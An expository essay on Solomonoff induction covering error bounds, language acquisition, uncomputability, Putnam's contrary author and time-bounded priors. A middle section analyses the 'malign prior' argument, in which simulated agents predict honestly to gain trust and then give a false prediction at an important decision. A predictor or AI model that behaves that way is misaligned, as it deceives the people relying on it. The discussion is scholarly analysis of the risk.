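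Chater and Vitányi complete the proof by converting the bound on divergence into a bound on squared error. For a binary symbol, the squared difference between the true and predicted probabilities is at most (ln 2)/2 times the divergence. The expected squared error, summed over an endless text, is therefore at most 0.35 × K(a). If the author's program is a million bits long, the prediction is off by more than 0.1 at an average of at most about 35 million of the text's infinitely many positions.

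A limit on the average error doesn't rule out much larger errors in some cases, but Hutter cites a bound that makes them unlikely. It uses a related measure of error, the squared Hellinger distance, whose expected total is at most K(a) × ln 2. The probability that the actual total exceeds this limit by 10 or more is below 1%.

### How much text the guarantee needs

The limit on the total loss is the same for a short text and a long one, so the loss per token depends on the length. For an author with a million-bit program:

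| Length of text in tokens | Largest expected excess loss per token, in bits |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 10 |
| 10 million | 0.1 |
| 1 billion | 0.001 |

The predictor does practically as well as the true author over a billion tokens, but the guarantee is useless over a thousand, because guessing uniformly among 100,000 tokens gives a loss of only 16.6 bits per token.

However, dominance holds for every author at once, including crude ones with short programs. Suppose the million-bit author has a loss of 3 bits per token, and a rough imitation with a 10,000-bit program has a loss of 8. On a text of 10,000 tokens, comparison with the true author guarantees only that the predictor's loss is below 103 bits per token, while comparison with the imitation guarantees that it is at most 9. The imitation gives the better guarantee up to 198,000 tokens, so the predictor can do reasonably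 well early on even if the true author's program is long.

Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* points out that the list also contains an exact copy of anyone trying to predict the text. If a computer can simulate a person, the ideal predictor's total loss can exceed that person's by at most a fixed number of bits, although the number would be enormous.

### Learning a language from examples alone

Children hear many sentences, but adults seldom tell them which sentences are wrong. Many linguists have concluded that children must be born knowing part of the grammar, since hearing correct sentences can't show what the language forbids. One textbook makes this argument about "Who do you think that will win?", which English speakers reject although they accept it without "that".

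Chater and Vitányi tested the argument on an ideal learner, the Solomonoff predictor. The learner hears only grammatical speech, from a source that a computer could imitate using random bits. It gets evidence from what people do not say. Someone who has heard "went" thousands of times and never "goed" can reasonably conclude that "goed" is not a word.

Suppose one grammar allows only "went", and a more permissive grammar gives "went" and "goed" equal probability. If the permissive grammar's program is 20 bits shorter, it starts with about a million times the weight. Each "went" halves that advantage, so the two grammars have equal weight after 20 examples, and the strict grammar has 1,024 times the weight after 30. If the permissive grammar instead gave "goed" a probability of only 1%, each "went" would reduce its advantage by just 0.0145 bits, and it would take about 1,380 examples to cancel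 the 20 bits.

Chater and Vitányi turn this into a general theorem. Let Δ be the probability that the learner gives to ungrammatical next words at some point in the speech. This leaves only 1 − Δ for the grammatical words, so the learner needs at least log₂(1/(1 − Δ)) extra bits on average, which is at least 1.44 × Δ. The expected total of extra bits over all words is at most K(a), so the expected total of Δ is at most 0.69 × K(a). Their printed theorem has the looser limit of 1.44 × K(a), but their proof gives the tighter one. If the learner guessed every next word, the expected number of ungrammatical guesses would be finite even in an endless conversation.

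The learner can also make the opposite error and treat good sentences as nearly impossible. Chater and Vitányi show that, on average, the learner underestimates the probability of at most K(a)/log₂(f/e) words by a factor of f or more, where e is about 2.718. For a million-bit source and a factor of 100, the limit is about 192,000 words.

The theorem and a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold are both correct, though they may seem to conflict. Gold showed that no learner can identify every language from examples alone if the possibilities include all finite languages and at least one infinite one. His learner has to settle on exactly the right set of sentences from any text that eventually includes them all, even one rigged so that "goed" is correct but first appears after a billion uses of "went". Chater and Vitányi require only good predictions on average, for speech from a computable source. Their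 standard seems closer to what children achieve, since two native speakers may disagree about endlessly many odd sentences and still talk to each other without trouble.

The result counters a claim of logical impossibility, but it explains little about actual children. Chater and Vitányi acknowledge that no brain could do the ideal learner's calculation and that the theorem assumes unlimited speech. The limit on ungrammatical guesses is also weak at a realistic scale. For a million-bit source it is 693,000, or about one word in every 14 over ten million words. The true source may be much longer than a million bits, because K(a) covers everything that determines what people say, including their knowledge of the world.

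### The choice of machine

Program lengths depend on the programming language, so each universal machine gives a different Solomonoff predictor. The invariance theorem limits how much these lengths can differ. Any universal machine can simulate any other after reading a fixed description of it, called a compiler, so changing machines adds at most the compiler's length to every K(a).

Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, illustrates the compiler with an invented version of Python in which the programmer must type every letter of a command ten times. Long programs would become ten times longer, except that Python has a command, "exec", that runs quoted text as a program. The programmer can type "exec" the long way once and put an ordinary program in the quotation marks. This wrapper takes 44 characters, or about 350 bits, however long the program is.

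A fixed limit on the extra loss can still be large. Leike and Hutter prove that mixing any author on the list with a universal mixture gives another universal mixture. We could therefore give 99.9% of the prior weight to the satirist from the short list and divide the remaining 0.1% as before. The new predictor's total loss would exceed the old one's by at most 10 bits, which is negligible over a long book, but their predictions for the first few words of a recipe could be completely different. Some machines are even worse. If a machine has no programs shorter than m bits, the error bound is useless for the first m bits of text.

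Most of Leike and Hutter's examples concern agents that act, where a bad prior can do permanent damage. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a universal mixture to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Their "dogmatic prior" gives most of the weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows a certain fixed policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. An agent with this prior follows the policy as long as it expects at least a small reward from doing so. Because it never departs from the policy, it never learns that doing so wouldn't end its rewards. In one example, the agent gets a point for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI follows the policy and scores worse than random guessing would.

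A pure predictor avoids this problem because it receives the next word whatever it predicted. Each wrong prediction reduces the weight of the authors who made it, so the text eventually corrects a bad prior. This correction fails if people act on the predictions in ways that determine what text the predictor receives next.

Nobody has found a natural choice of machine. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, which failed because the ranking he wanted does not exist. We could insist on a machine with short compilers to and from some familiar machine, but then we would have to choose the familiar machine. Chater and Vitányi are less worried, at least about grammar. They estimate that a few hundred or at most a few thousand bits would describe the basic apparatus of several standard grammatical theories, so the choice among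 these theories matters little to a learner who hears plenty of speech. The objection is serious for short texts but minor for long ones, because a thousand extra bits adds 10 bits per word over a hundred words but only 0.001 bits per word over a million.

### Authors that no computer can imitate

Solomonoff's list leaves out authors that are not computable, and human beings might be among them. Chater and Vitányi reply that the restriction is milder than it sounds. The machine receives random bits, so its output can depend on coin tosses, the weather or noise in the speaker's brain. Only the rules that turn these influences into speech have to be computable, which is a standard assumption in cognitive science, though Chater and Vitányi accept that nobody can verify it.

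They exclude some processes that depend on a number with infinitely many digits, such as a coin whose probability of heads is uncomputable. Dominance helps here because it holds for every text, whoever wrote it. Suppose the coin's bias is close to 1/2, and a program stores it rounded to ten binary places. The program's average loss per toss is then less than a millionth of a bit above that of a predictor that knows the exact bias. The Solomonoff predictor's total loss is at most K bits above the program's, where K is the program's length, so over a million tosses the missing digits add less than one bit to its average total loss.

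An uncomputable author is therefore a problem only if no computable author closely approximates it. It is hard to see how anyone could show this from a finite text, since for any such text there is a program that prints it exactly.

### Programs that contain agents

A program's length does not limit how long it can run. A very short program can simulate a whole universe for billions of years, and intelligent creatures may evolve inside it. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that such creatures could take partial control of the Solomonoff predictor's output. Xu later set out the argument in detail.

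Suppose people use the predictor on data from a camera and base important decisions on its predictions. One program on the list simulates a different universe and prints the state of a particular spot in it at regular intervals. The inhabitants of that universe discover its laws and realise that their universe may be a program on someone's list. They work out where people are likely to use such a predictor, simulate the camera and make the spot reproduce the camera's data. The program gains posterior weight as long as its predictions are right. Just before an important decision, the inhabitants change the output to steer the decision their way.

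Xu estimates how short such a program could be, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. In a suitable language, the rules take about 4 to 6 bytes, a starting pattern that might lead to intelligent life takes 8 more, and an instruction for which cell to print takes about 2. Xu estimates that a universe with such creatures would take 10 to 1,000 bytes. A program that predicts the camera by modelling our universe has to specify that universe and then locate the camera in it, which could take a lot of information. The creatures need less information for the location because they only care about places where somebody is using the predictor for something important. Xu guesses that they gain a factor of a million to a billion by concentrating on users whose machine favours their universe, and another factor of a thousand by concentrating on important decisions.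 Together these reduce the information needed by 30 to 40 bits.

The convergence theorem does not rule this out. Suppose the creatures' program has 99.9% of the posterior weight and an honest program has the rest. When the creatures give a false prediction, the predictor loses about 10 bits, their program drops to zero weight and the honest program takes over. If the honest program is a million bits long, the theorem allows up to 100,000 such errors. It doesn't restrict when they happen, so one could fall on the decision that matters most. In the comments on Wyeth (2025), *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, one person argued that the error bounds make the predictor safe, and another replied that agents could predict well for as long as they liked before making a false prediction.

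Xu argues that a program whose simulated creatures predict honestly and then switch need not be longer than one whose creatures stay honest. The creatures decide to switch, so the program doesn't need an instruction for it. Another objection is that creatures from different universes might push in opposite directions and cancel each other out. Xu replies that prior weight falls so steeply with program length that one simple universe could dominate, or that a hundred groups could each make the attempt with a probability of 1%.

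A more technical objection is that the creatures can't know which spot in their universe the program prints. In a discussion under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critic argued that the creatures' guesses could be no better than chance, however intelligent they were. Christiano answered that they could ignore the spots that nobody can control and write their message in many of the others at once. It also takes a very lucky guess to find a program that prints the data from one camera on Earth, and nobody built the camera to be easy to find. This reply is fair, but it depends on how the two kinds of luck compare, which neither side calculated.

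Wyeth at first rejected the argument but came to take it more seriously. The Solomonoff predictor has no built-in assumption that its data come from a device someone is using to make predictions. A spot inside a star is as good a candidate as a camera on an inhabited planet, so an honest program needs extra bits to rule out the star. In a universe full of intelligent life, a description of where intelligent users are may be much shorter. Wyeth still guesses that the predictor is safe "in practice", because the argument requires so many conditions to hold. The other universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have enough computing power for huge simulations, and its inhabitants must care about influencing worlds they will never see.

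The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different difficulty in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). Creatures inside a computable program cannot compute the Solomonoff predictor, so they can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could only simulate people using a workable substitute, which would probably favour fast programs and so exclude slow simulations of whole universes. One commenter replied that the creatures would need only a rough understanding of the predictor, just as an expert competing with nine others to advise a government can guess what will win its trust without building a copy of it. nostalgebraist answered that a small departure from an ideal can change the outcome completely, as the thin layer of slowed air around an aeroplane wing does in aerodynamics. So whether the danger applies to predictors that people could run depends on how those predictors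 differ from Solomonoff's.

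## Why no program can compute the ideal prediction

Solomonoff's predictor has an exact definition, but no program can compute it, even with unlimited time and memory. One proof uses the fact that some programs in the predictor's sum may run forever without printing the text. Another proof, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, shows that for any predictor a computer can run, a computer can also write a text on which that predictor does no better than a coin toss.

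### Adding up programs that may never finish

The ideal prediction depends on M(x), the probability that a random program prints the text x. A computer can approach M(x) from below by running all programs side by side and adding each program's contribution once it has printed x, but the computer cannot tell how close its estimate is.

A change to the toy machine from the previous section shows why no program can compute the ideal prediction. Suppose that the input 111 now makes the machine test the whole numbers one after another for some rare property, and print 0101 only if it finds a number that has it. The copying and alternating programs finish quickly and bring the estimate of M(0101) to 0.281. The true value is 0.406 if the search ever succeeds and 0.281 if it never does. Even a billion failed tests would not settle which value is correct, because a later number could still have the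 property.

A short argument shows that no method can compute the total, even one that avoids following every program. Suppose a computer could calculate M(x) to any precision, and we wanted to know whether a certain 50-bit program will ever print x. We would run all the programs in parallel until the estimate was less than 2^(−50) below M(x). If the 50-bit program had not printed x by then, it never would, because its contribution of 2^(−50) would push the estimate above M(x).

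We could use the same method to find out whether any given program ever stops. We would write a new program that runs the given one and prints x if the given one stops, then check whether the new program ever prints x. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide in every case whether other programs stop. So no program can compute M(x).

### Why the next symbol is harder still

The predicted probability that the next bit is 0 is M(x0) divided by M(x). The estimates of these two numbers can only rise, but their ratio can move in either direction. Here is what happens if the toy machine's search succeeds and the program prints 0101, then much later another 0:

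| Latest event | Estimate of M(0101) | Estimate of M(01010) | Estimated probability of 0 next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copying program finishes | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.5 |
| The alternating program finishes | 0.281 | 0.266 | 0.944 |
| The search succeeds and the program prints 0101 | 0.406 | 0.266 | 0.654 |
| The same program prints another 0 | 0.406 | 0.391 | 0.962 |

A quantity is limit computable if some program produces a series of estimates that approaches the right value, even if the estimates sometimes move away from it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, describe such a program as an "anytime algorithm". Its user can stop it at any time and read off an answer, which will be close to correct if the program has run for long enough, but the user doesn't know how long that takes.

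Leike and Hutter proved that the next-symbol prediction is limit computable, but that no program can approach it through estimates that only rise or only fall. Estimates of M(x) only rise, so a single estimate above 0.4 confirms that M(x) exceeds 0.4. Estimates of a prediction can also fall, so to confirm that it exceeds 0.9 we would need to know that no later estimate will drop back, and no finite run of the program can check all the later estimates.

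Rescaling the predictions for 0 and 1 so that they add up to 1 does not make them easier to compute. Removing the programs that stop printing makes the predictions harder to compute, because a computer would then have to identify the programs that print forever. For some universal machines, the remaining probabilities are not even limit computable. Leike and Hutter argue that a theoretical ideal is useless if no ordinary computer can approximate it, so it should at least be limit computable. Solomonoff's original predictor meets this standard.

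### The contrary author

Putnam published his argument in 1963 as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap, who was looking for a formula for how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2018) recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam treated such a formula as the design for a learning machine. The best possible machine should be able to run on a computer, and it should eventually detect any pattern that a computer could generate. Putnam proved that no machine can meet both conditions.

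The proof uses an author built to defeat one particular predictor. Before writing each bit, this contrary author runs the predictor on the text so far and then writes whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. If a computer can run the predictor, it can also run the contrary author.

Take a simple predictor that estimates the probability of a 1 from the share of 1s so far, after adding one imaginary 0 and one imaginary 1 to the count:

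| Text so far | Predicted probability of 1 | Bit the contrary author writes | Log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |

The contrary text is 010101…, an easy pattern to continue. Over a million symbols, the predictor loses about 1,000,010 bits, slightly more than if it had given both symbols a probability of 1/2 each time. The toy machine's alternating program has a weight of 1/4, so a predictor based on that machine would lose at most 2 bits in total on this text.

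A more sophisticated predictor will usually have a more complicated contrary text, but the calculation is the same. The bit that appears always has a predicted probability of 1/2 or less, so the predictor's loss on it is at least 1 bit. Over a million bits, the total loss is at least a million bits.

The Solomonoff predictor loses far less on the same text. The contrary author assigns probability 1 to every bit it writes, so its own loss is zero. Its program consists of the computable predictor's program and a short routine that compares two probabilities and writes a bit. By dominance, the Solomonoff predictor's total loss is at most the length of this combined program, plus a constant that depends on the choice of universal machine. If the computable predictor's program is 80,000 bits long and the routine and the constant add 1,000, the limit is 81,000 bits, however long the text is. Over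 a billion bits of text, the computable predictor loses at least a billion bits.

For a large predictor, the difference takes longer to appear. A language model with a billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, has a program of about 16 billion bits, and the bound doesn't show which predictor is better until the contrary text is longer than that. But a model with 100,000 tokens to choose from can lose more per symbol. At each step, the least likely token has a probability of at most 1/100,000, so the model loses at least 16.6 bits per token against a contrary author who always writes it.

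Adding the contrary author to the predictor's list does not solve the problem, because the enlarged predictor is a new program with its own contrary author.

Leike and Hutter give another proof that the Solomonoff predictor is uncomputable by applying the same argument to it. If a program could compute its predictions, its contrary author would also be computable and so would be on its list. The predictor would then lose at least 1 bit on every symbol of the contrary text, yet its total loss could never exceed a fixed limit. Both can't be true, so although the contrary text exists, no program can write it or compute the predictions.

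Sterkenburg adapts Putnam's construction to show that the next-symbol predictions cannot have estimates that only rise. If they did, a program could write 0s until the estimates showed that the predictor gave another 0 a probability above 1/2, and then write a 1. The program would always reach that point, because the probability would eventually exceed 1/2 if the 0s never stopped. It could repeat this forever, and each 1 would add more than 1 bit to the predictor's loss. The predictor's total loss on a computable text would therefore have no limit, which contradicts dominance.

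### Probabilities very close to 1/2

The contrary author must find out which of two probabilities is smaller. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) uses the standard definition of a computable probability, under which a program can calculate the probability to any precision we ask for. If the probability of a 1 is exactly 1/2, the program might return 0.5001, then 0.49999, then 0.500001 as we ask for more precision, and the comparison would never end.

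The contrary author can avoid this by accepting a small error. It calculates the probability of a 1 to within one part in a million, writes 1 if the result is 1/2 or less, and otherwise writes 0. The true probability of the bit it writes is then at most 0.500001, so the predictor loses at least 0.999997 bits on it. Over a million bits of text, the predictor loses at least 999,997 bits.

For an endless text, the contrary author can use an error of 1/4 for the first bit, 1/8 for the second, and so on. The approximations then reduce the predictor's guaranteed loss by less than 1.5 bits in total. The difficulty does not arise if the predictor outputs exact fractions, because a computer can always compare two fractions.

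### Universal or computable, but not both

Therefore, for every computable predictor, there is a computable text on which the predictor falls behind the Solomonoff predictor by an amount that grows without limit. This means no computable predictor can do almost as well as every computable author on every text.

A computable predictor may still do well on ordinary writing. The contrary author writes to defeat one particular predictor, and another may predict the same text easily, as with 010101…. The contrary author must also run that particular predictor before writing each symbol, so writing the text takes at least as much computing time as that predictor needs to predict it.

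Carnap replied that a theory of evidence need not cover every computable pattern. Putnam's example was a row of objects in which those at prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap said that no physicist would seriously consider such a law, and that he wanted to cover only laws in which each object depends on a fixed number of objects just before it. Putnam objected that scientists could discover the prime-number law if it were true. Carnap's position is consistent, but it gives up Solomonoff's goal of covering every computable pattern.

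Putnam also believed that scientists have a method to which his proof does not apply. They use the first proposed hypothesis that fits all the data so far, and if anyone ever proposes the true one, they will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kelly, Juhl and Glymour, replies that the method's success depends on where the proposals come from. No program can propose every computable pattern without also proposing rules that sometimes fail to give an answer, so the method needs an outside source of hypotheses. Given the same source, a weighted mixture of hypotheses would succeed too.

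Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* compares computable versions of these methods. If any computable method can learn to predict a certain collection of patterns, some computable Bayesian method can too. Working down a list to the first hypothesis that fits the data fails on some of these collections. But the powerful Bayesian methods cannot in general become highly confident in their predictions, however much data they receive.

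No program can list every computable pattern, which is also why Solomonoff's list includes programs that may stop printing. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains this with computable rules that turn one whole number into another. If a program could list all such rules as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, the rule g(k) = fₖ(k) + 1 would also be computable but would differ from every rule on the list. The contradiction disappears if the list may include rules that sometimes run forever, since fₖ(k) may then have no value. Similarly, a program can list every author that Solomonoff allowed, but it cannot list all those that never stop writing without including some that do.

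Solomonoff's predictor is limit computable, but counting every limit-computable predictor as a usable method doesn't solve the problem either. Each of these predictors has a contrary author that is also limit computable, so none of them does almost as well as all the rest. Sterkenburg shows that the same problem recurs however far we relax the definition in this way.

The conflict gets worse when the hypotheses can include statements of arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) studies probabilities for sentences in a logical language. If every truth of arithmetic must have probability 1, no formula of arithmetic can even define the probabilities, because it would also define arithmetic truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. Mercier and colleagues get definable probabilities by using provability instead of truth, but these are still uncomputable.

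### Whether an uncomputable ideal is useful

Solomonoff did not think the lack of a program was a serious problem. In 1997 he called his predictor "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems", and the abstract of his *Algorithmic Probability* (2009) states that its uncomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". Hutter, Legg and Vitányi (2007), who also support the theory, call uncomputability its main drawback, because people can only use approximations.

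There are good arguments on Solomonoff's side. Philosophers often study standards of perfect rationality that no human being can meet, on the grounds that people can still get closer to them. A computer that runs for long enough can also estimate M(x) as closely as anyone likes. In 1965 the logician Jaakko Hintikka pointed out that, if Putnam is right, any optimal method has to be uncomputable. It would then be odd to reject a proposed optimal method for being uncomputable.

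But anyone who needs a prediction has to stop the calculation at some point. Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter points out that if a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and so has a contrary author. If no program can make that decision, nobody has a method they can follow.

Neth argues that two replies by Solomonoff's defenders are incompatible. They answer the complaint that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary by saying that all Solomonoff predictors almost certainly agree in the long run. But nobody can compute these predictors, so the defenders also offer computable approximations, which may never agree with one another.

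Solomonoff predictors come to agree because each gives every text at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other gives it. Computable approximations have no such guarantee. As a contrary text gets longer, the approximation it was built to defeat gives it a probability that shrinks towards zero, while another approximation may keep giving it a substantial probability.

In a simple case based on one of Neth's examples, one predictor treats every bit as a fair coin toss, and its contrary text is 000…. Another predictor divides its weight equally between the coin and an author who writes only zeros. After ten zeros, the coin predictor still gives the next zero a probability of 0.5, while the mixture gives it 0.9995. They disagree even more about whether every later bit will be zero. The coin predictor gives this a probability of 0, while the mixture gives it 0.999, which rises towards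 1 as more zeros arrive. A 2018 theorem by Nielsen and Stewart, which Neth cites, shows that if one predictor gives some chance to an outcome that another rules out, the first must also give some chance to the two ending up in total disagreement.

Defenders could accept only approximations that all rule out the same texts. Neth answers that every approximation would then exclude some computable texts in advance, which is the kind of assumption Solomonoff's theory was supposed to avoid. Defenders could also say that their real probabilities are Solomonoff's and that the approximations are only calculating tools. Neth accepts that this would solve the problem, but doubts that a person or a machine can really hold probabilities it cannot compute. Comparing the approximations to other calculating tools does not help the defenders much, because a calculator's value for π has a known limit on its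 error and an estimate of the ideal prediction does not.

Still, Neth's argument shows only that agreement is not guaranteed. If two approximations both have the true author on their lists, both converge on that author's probabilities, and therefore on each other's. The dilemma is most serious for someone who wants a guarantee for every computable text, and matters less if a very long list is enough.

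In a harsher 2026 assessment, Sterkenburg questions whether "approximating the ideal" means anything. For any computable prediction method, we can design a universal machine that runs only that method within a chosen time limit. The method then counts as an approximation of the Solomonoff predictor for that machine. So machine learning would count as approaching the ideal whatever the field did.

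He also finds the ideal a poor guide for people who build predictors. They can't learn from it which of the infinitely many Solomonoff predictors to aim for or which approximations are better in the short run, and every approximation loses the universal guarantee. They can still take the advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible, but that hardly requires the theory. The theory also doesn't show that simple hypotheses deserve more weight, because the guarantee only requires giving every author some weight.

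Sterkenburg applies this to a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues, who found that a neural network with randomly chosen parameters tended to compute simple functions. They measured simplicity with a common compression method and suggested a connection with Solomonoff's theory. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but thinks the connection adds little. In his view, researchers should ask what assumptions about the data underlie a network's bias toward some functions, and when those assumptions are appropriate.

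The best reply to Sterkenburg is that a computable mixture keeps its guarantee for every author on its list. Following the advice to consider many hypotheses lengthens the list, but this raises the limit on the mixture's extra loss only by a small amount that can be calculated exactly. Sterkenburg can accept this, because the proof concerns ordinary mixtures and does not need an uncomputable ideal. His objection about choosing between approximations also stands, because ranking them requires something that Solomonoff's definition leaves out, such as how long each program takes to run.

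## Whether a time limit makes the ideal predictor practical

Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable because some programs on its list may run forever. If we stop every program after a fixed number of steps, a computer can calculate the predictions exactly, and they keep most of the original guarantee. But no known method does the calculation fast enough to be practical, and whether one could exist depends on whether the assumption behind most of cryptography is true.

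### Stopping every program after t steps

The time-bounded universal distribution is the distribution of outputs of a universal computer that we feed random bits and stop after t steps. In t steps the computer can read at most t bits, so there are only 2^t inputs to consider:

M_t(x) = (number of t-bit inputs for which the output begins with x) / 2^t

The time limit solves the problem with the toy machine that searched the whole numbers for a rare property. If the search has not succeeded by step t, the machine adds nothing to M_t(0101), even if the search would succeed later.

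Dominance still holds with a time limit, as Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira explain in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026). Suppose an author has a program of ℓ bits that writes x fast enough for the universal computer to simulate it within the time limit. Then M_t(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓ) × P(x | a), for the same reason as before, and the predictor's total loss exceeds the author's by at most ℓ bits.

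The proof that every computable predictor has a contrary author still applies to the time-limited predictor. But the contrary author has to run the predictor, which means going through 2^t inputs, so it exceeds the time limit and is not on the list.

However, trying every input would take far too long. A 300-bit program is about as long as a 37-character line of code, and there are 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, such programs. A computer that tested a billion billion of them per second would need about 6 × 10^64 years.

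Random sampling is no better. It would involve running random programs for t steps, keeping those whose output begins with x, and seeing what they print next. Only a fraction M_t(x) of the programs would match x. The best language models have a loss of about 0.6 bits per character on news. Even at that rate, the predictor's total loss would reach 300 bits after 500 characters, and only one program in 2^300 would match.

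### Levin search and the speed prior

Under a fixed limit, a program that finishes at once counts the same as one that finishes at the last step. In the 1970s, Leonid Levin found a more gradual way to count time. Levin search solves any problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. In round k, it runs every program of ℓ bits for 2^(k−ℓ) steps and checks the outputs. Each extra bit of length halves the time a program gets, so the whole round takes at most about 2^k steps.

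Suppose a 20-bit program solves the problem in 1,024 (2^10) steps. Levin search finds the solution in round 30, after about two billion steps in total. In general, the search takes about 2^(ℓ+1) times as long as an ℓ-bit program that solves the problem, however large the problem is. Its running time is therefore within a constant factor of any other method's on large enough problems, but for a 300-bit program that factor is about 4 × 10^90.

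A measure of complexity called Kt counts each doubling of running time as one more bit of program length. The Kt of a text is the smallest sum of program length in bits and the base-2 logarithm of running time, among all programs that produce it. A 300-bit program that runs for about a million steps has a sum of about 320, and so does a 310-bit program that runs for about a thousand.

Speed priors, which Jürgen Schmidhuber first proposed in 2002, apply this idea to prediction. In a simple version, an ℓ-bit program that prints x in t steps adds 2^(−ℓ)/t to the total instead of 2^(−ℓ). The penalty is small for fast authors. The predictor's total loss exceeds such an author's by at most ℓ + log₂ t bits, so a trillion steps add only 40 bits to the limit. A program that simulates a universe for 10^60 steps gets a penalty of 199 bits, far more than the 30 to 40 bits that Xu thought scheming creatures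 might gain by concentrating on important users. But an honest program that simulates our own universe gets the same penalty, so a speed prior favours shortcuts of every kind.

Unlike Solomonoff's total, this one has a known limit on its error. After t steps, the programs that have not yet printed x can add at most 1/t in total. The calculation is still slow, because the totals are tiny. If the total for a text is about 2^(−300), an error of 1/t is small enough only when t is well above 2^300.

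### Text that is easy to write and hard to predict

For some texts, even a cleverer method probably could not avoid the search, because writing them takes much less work than predicting them. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives the example of a page where a hash appears before the text it came from. A hash function scrambles any text into a short string of fixed length. Computing the hash takes a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from it.

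Suppose an author chooses a random key of 128 bits and computes its 256-bit hash. The order in which the author prints them makes no difference to a predictor with unlimited time, but it makes a large difference to an efficient one:

| Order on the page | Loss with unlimited time, in bits | Loss of an efficient predictor, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Key, then hash | 128 + 0 = 128 | 128 + 0 = 128 |
| Hash, then key | 128 + 0 = 128 | 256 + 128 = 384 |

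The figures assume that the hash function is secure and that both predictors are given the function the author used. A predictor with unlimited time can list the hashes of all 2^128 keys, so it can rule out every other value and look up the key once the hash appears. The hash looks like 256 coin tosses to an efficient predictor, and the key looks like 128 more.

Yudkowsky concludes that a predictor may need to be more capable than the writer it predicts. Another example is a list that gives the product of two large primes, followed by the primes. To predict the primes, the model has to factor the product, which is much harder than the multiplication the writer did. So training a model to predict human writing does not limit the model to human ability.

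Paul Christiano agreed about the limit but replied that the loss function doesn't settle an important question about how a model does its most useful thinking. The model might think in order to predict what a person would write, or its thinking might consist of making that prediction. Christiano suggested comparing a model's direct forecast of how a news story ends with its prediction of a person reasoning about the ending step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, part of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. A perfect predictor would not need to copy, but Christiano expected AI to transform the world long before models came near that limit.

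We also learn little about a far-from-perfect predictor from the difficulty of perfect prediction. A participant in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post gave the analogy of a rock-paper-scissors game in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but winning a third of the games is easy. Another participant argued that a predictor with limited resources would not use them on text this hard to predict. That seems right for the hash page, where every efficient predictor loses about the same 384 bits and extra effort does not reduce the loss.

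The gap is much wider when the author is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long text that no efficient program can tell from coin tosses. Suppose the seed has 128 bits, the generator's program has 10,000, and the text has a million. The total loss of M_t is at most 10,128 bits, because a random input begins with the program and the right seed with probability 2^(−10,128). An efficient predictor loses about a million bits, because one that did noticeably better could be used to tell the text from coin tosses.

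Unlike a contrary author, a pseudorandom author writes quickly and defeats every efficient predictor at once.

### When universal prediction is feasible

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist, but they exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is quick to compute, but no efficient program can usually find an input that gives a particular output. "Efficient" here means polynomial time, so the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length. In *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*, Impagliazzo and Levin (1990) connected one-way functions to universal extrapolation, which means efficiently predicting how any sequence continues if an efficient but unknown process produces it. They stated that this is possible "precisely when cryptography is not".

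The formal statement is about estimating M_t(x), because dividing the estimate for a text plus a possible continuation by the estimate for the text alone predicts how likely that continuation is. An efficient program can estimate M_t(x) to within a small percentage, for nearly all the texts that an unknown fast author would write, if and only if one-way functions do not exist.

One direction uses the pseudorandom author. Johan Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby showed how to turn any one-way function into a pseudorandom generator. In the example above, every text from the generator has an M_t of at least 2^(−10,128). A million coin tosses produce a text with M_t above 2^(−999,900) with probability less than 2^(−100), because the M_t values of all million-bit texts add up to at most 1. Even a very rough estimate of M_t would therefore separate the generator's texts from coin tosses,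 which is impossible if the generator is secure.

The other direction turns prediction into the inversion of a function:

1. Let f be the function that takes t random bits, runs the universal computer on them for t steps and returns the first n symbols of output. It is quick to compute.
2. If one-way functions do not exist, an efficient program can invert f on typical outputs. Impagliazzo and Luby had shown in 1989 that an efficient program could then also choose almost evenly among all the inputs that give the same output.
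3. Given the text x, use this program to choose an input that prints x, and let the computer continue from there.
4. The next symbol is a random draw from the mixture prediction. Repeating the procedure gives estimates of the probabilities.

Step 3 picks each author with probability equal to its posterior weight, along with a set of coin tosses that would have made that author write x. For the toy machine and the text 0101, if the candidates include the program that prints 0101 and stops, the procedure would choose the alternating program 62% of the time, the stopping program 31% and the copying program 8%. These percentages are the posterior weights, and the procedure matches them without going through the list.

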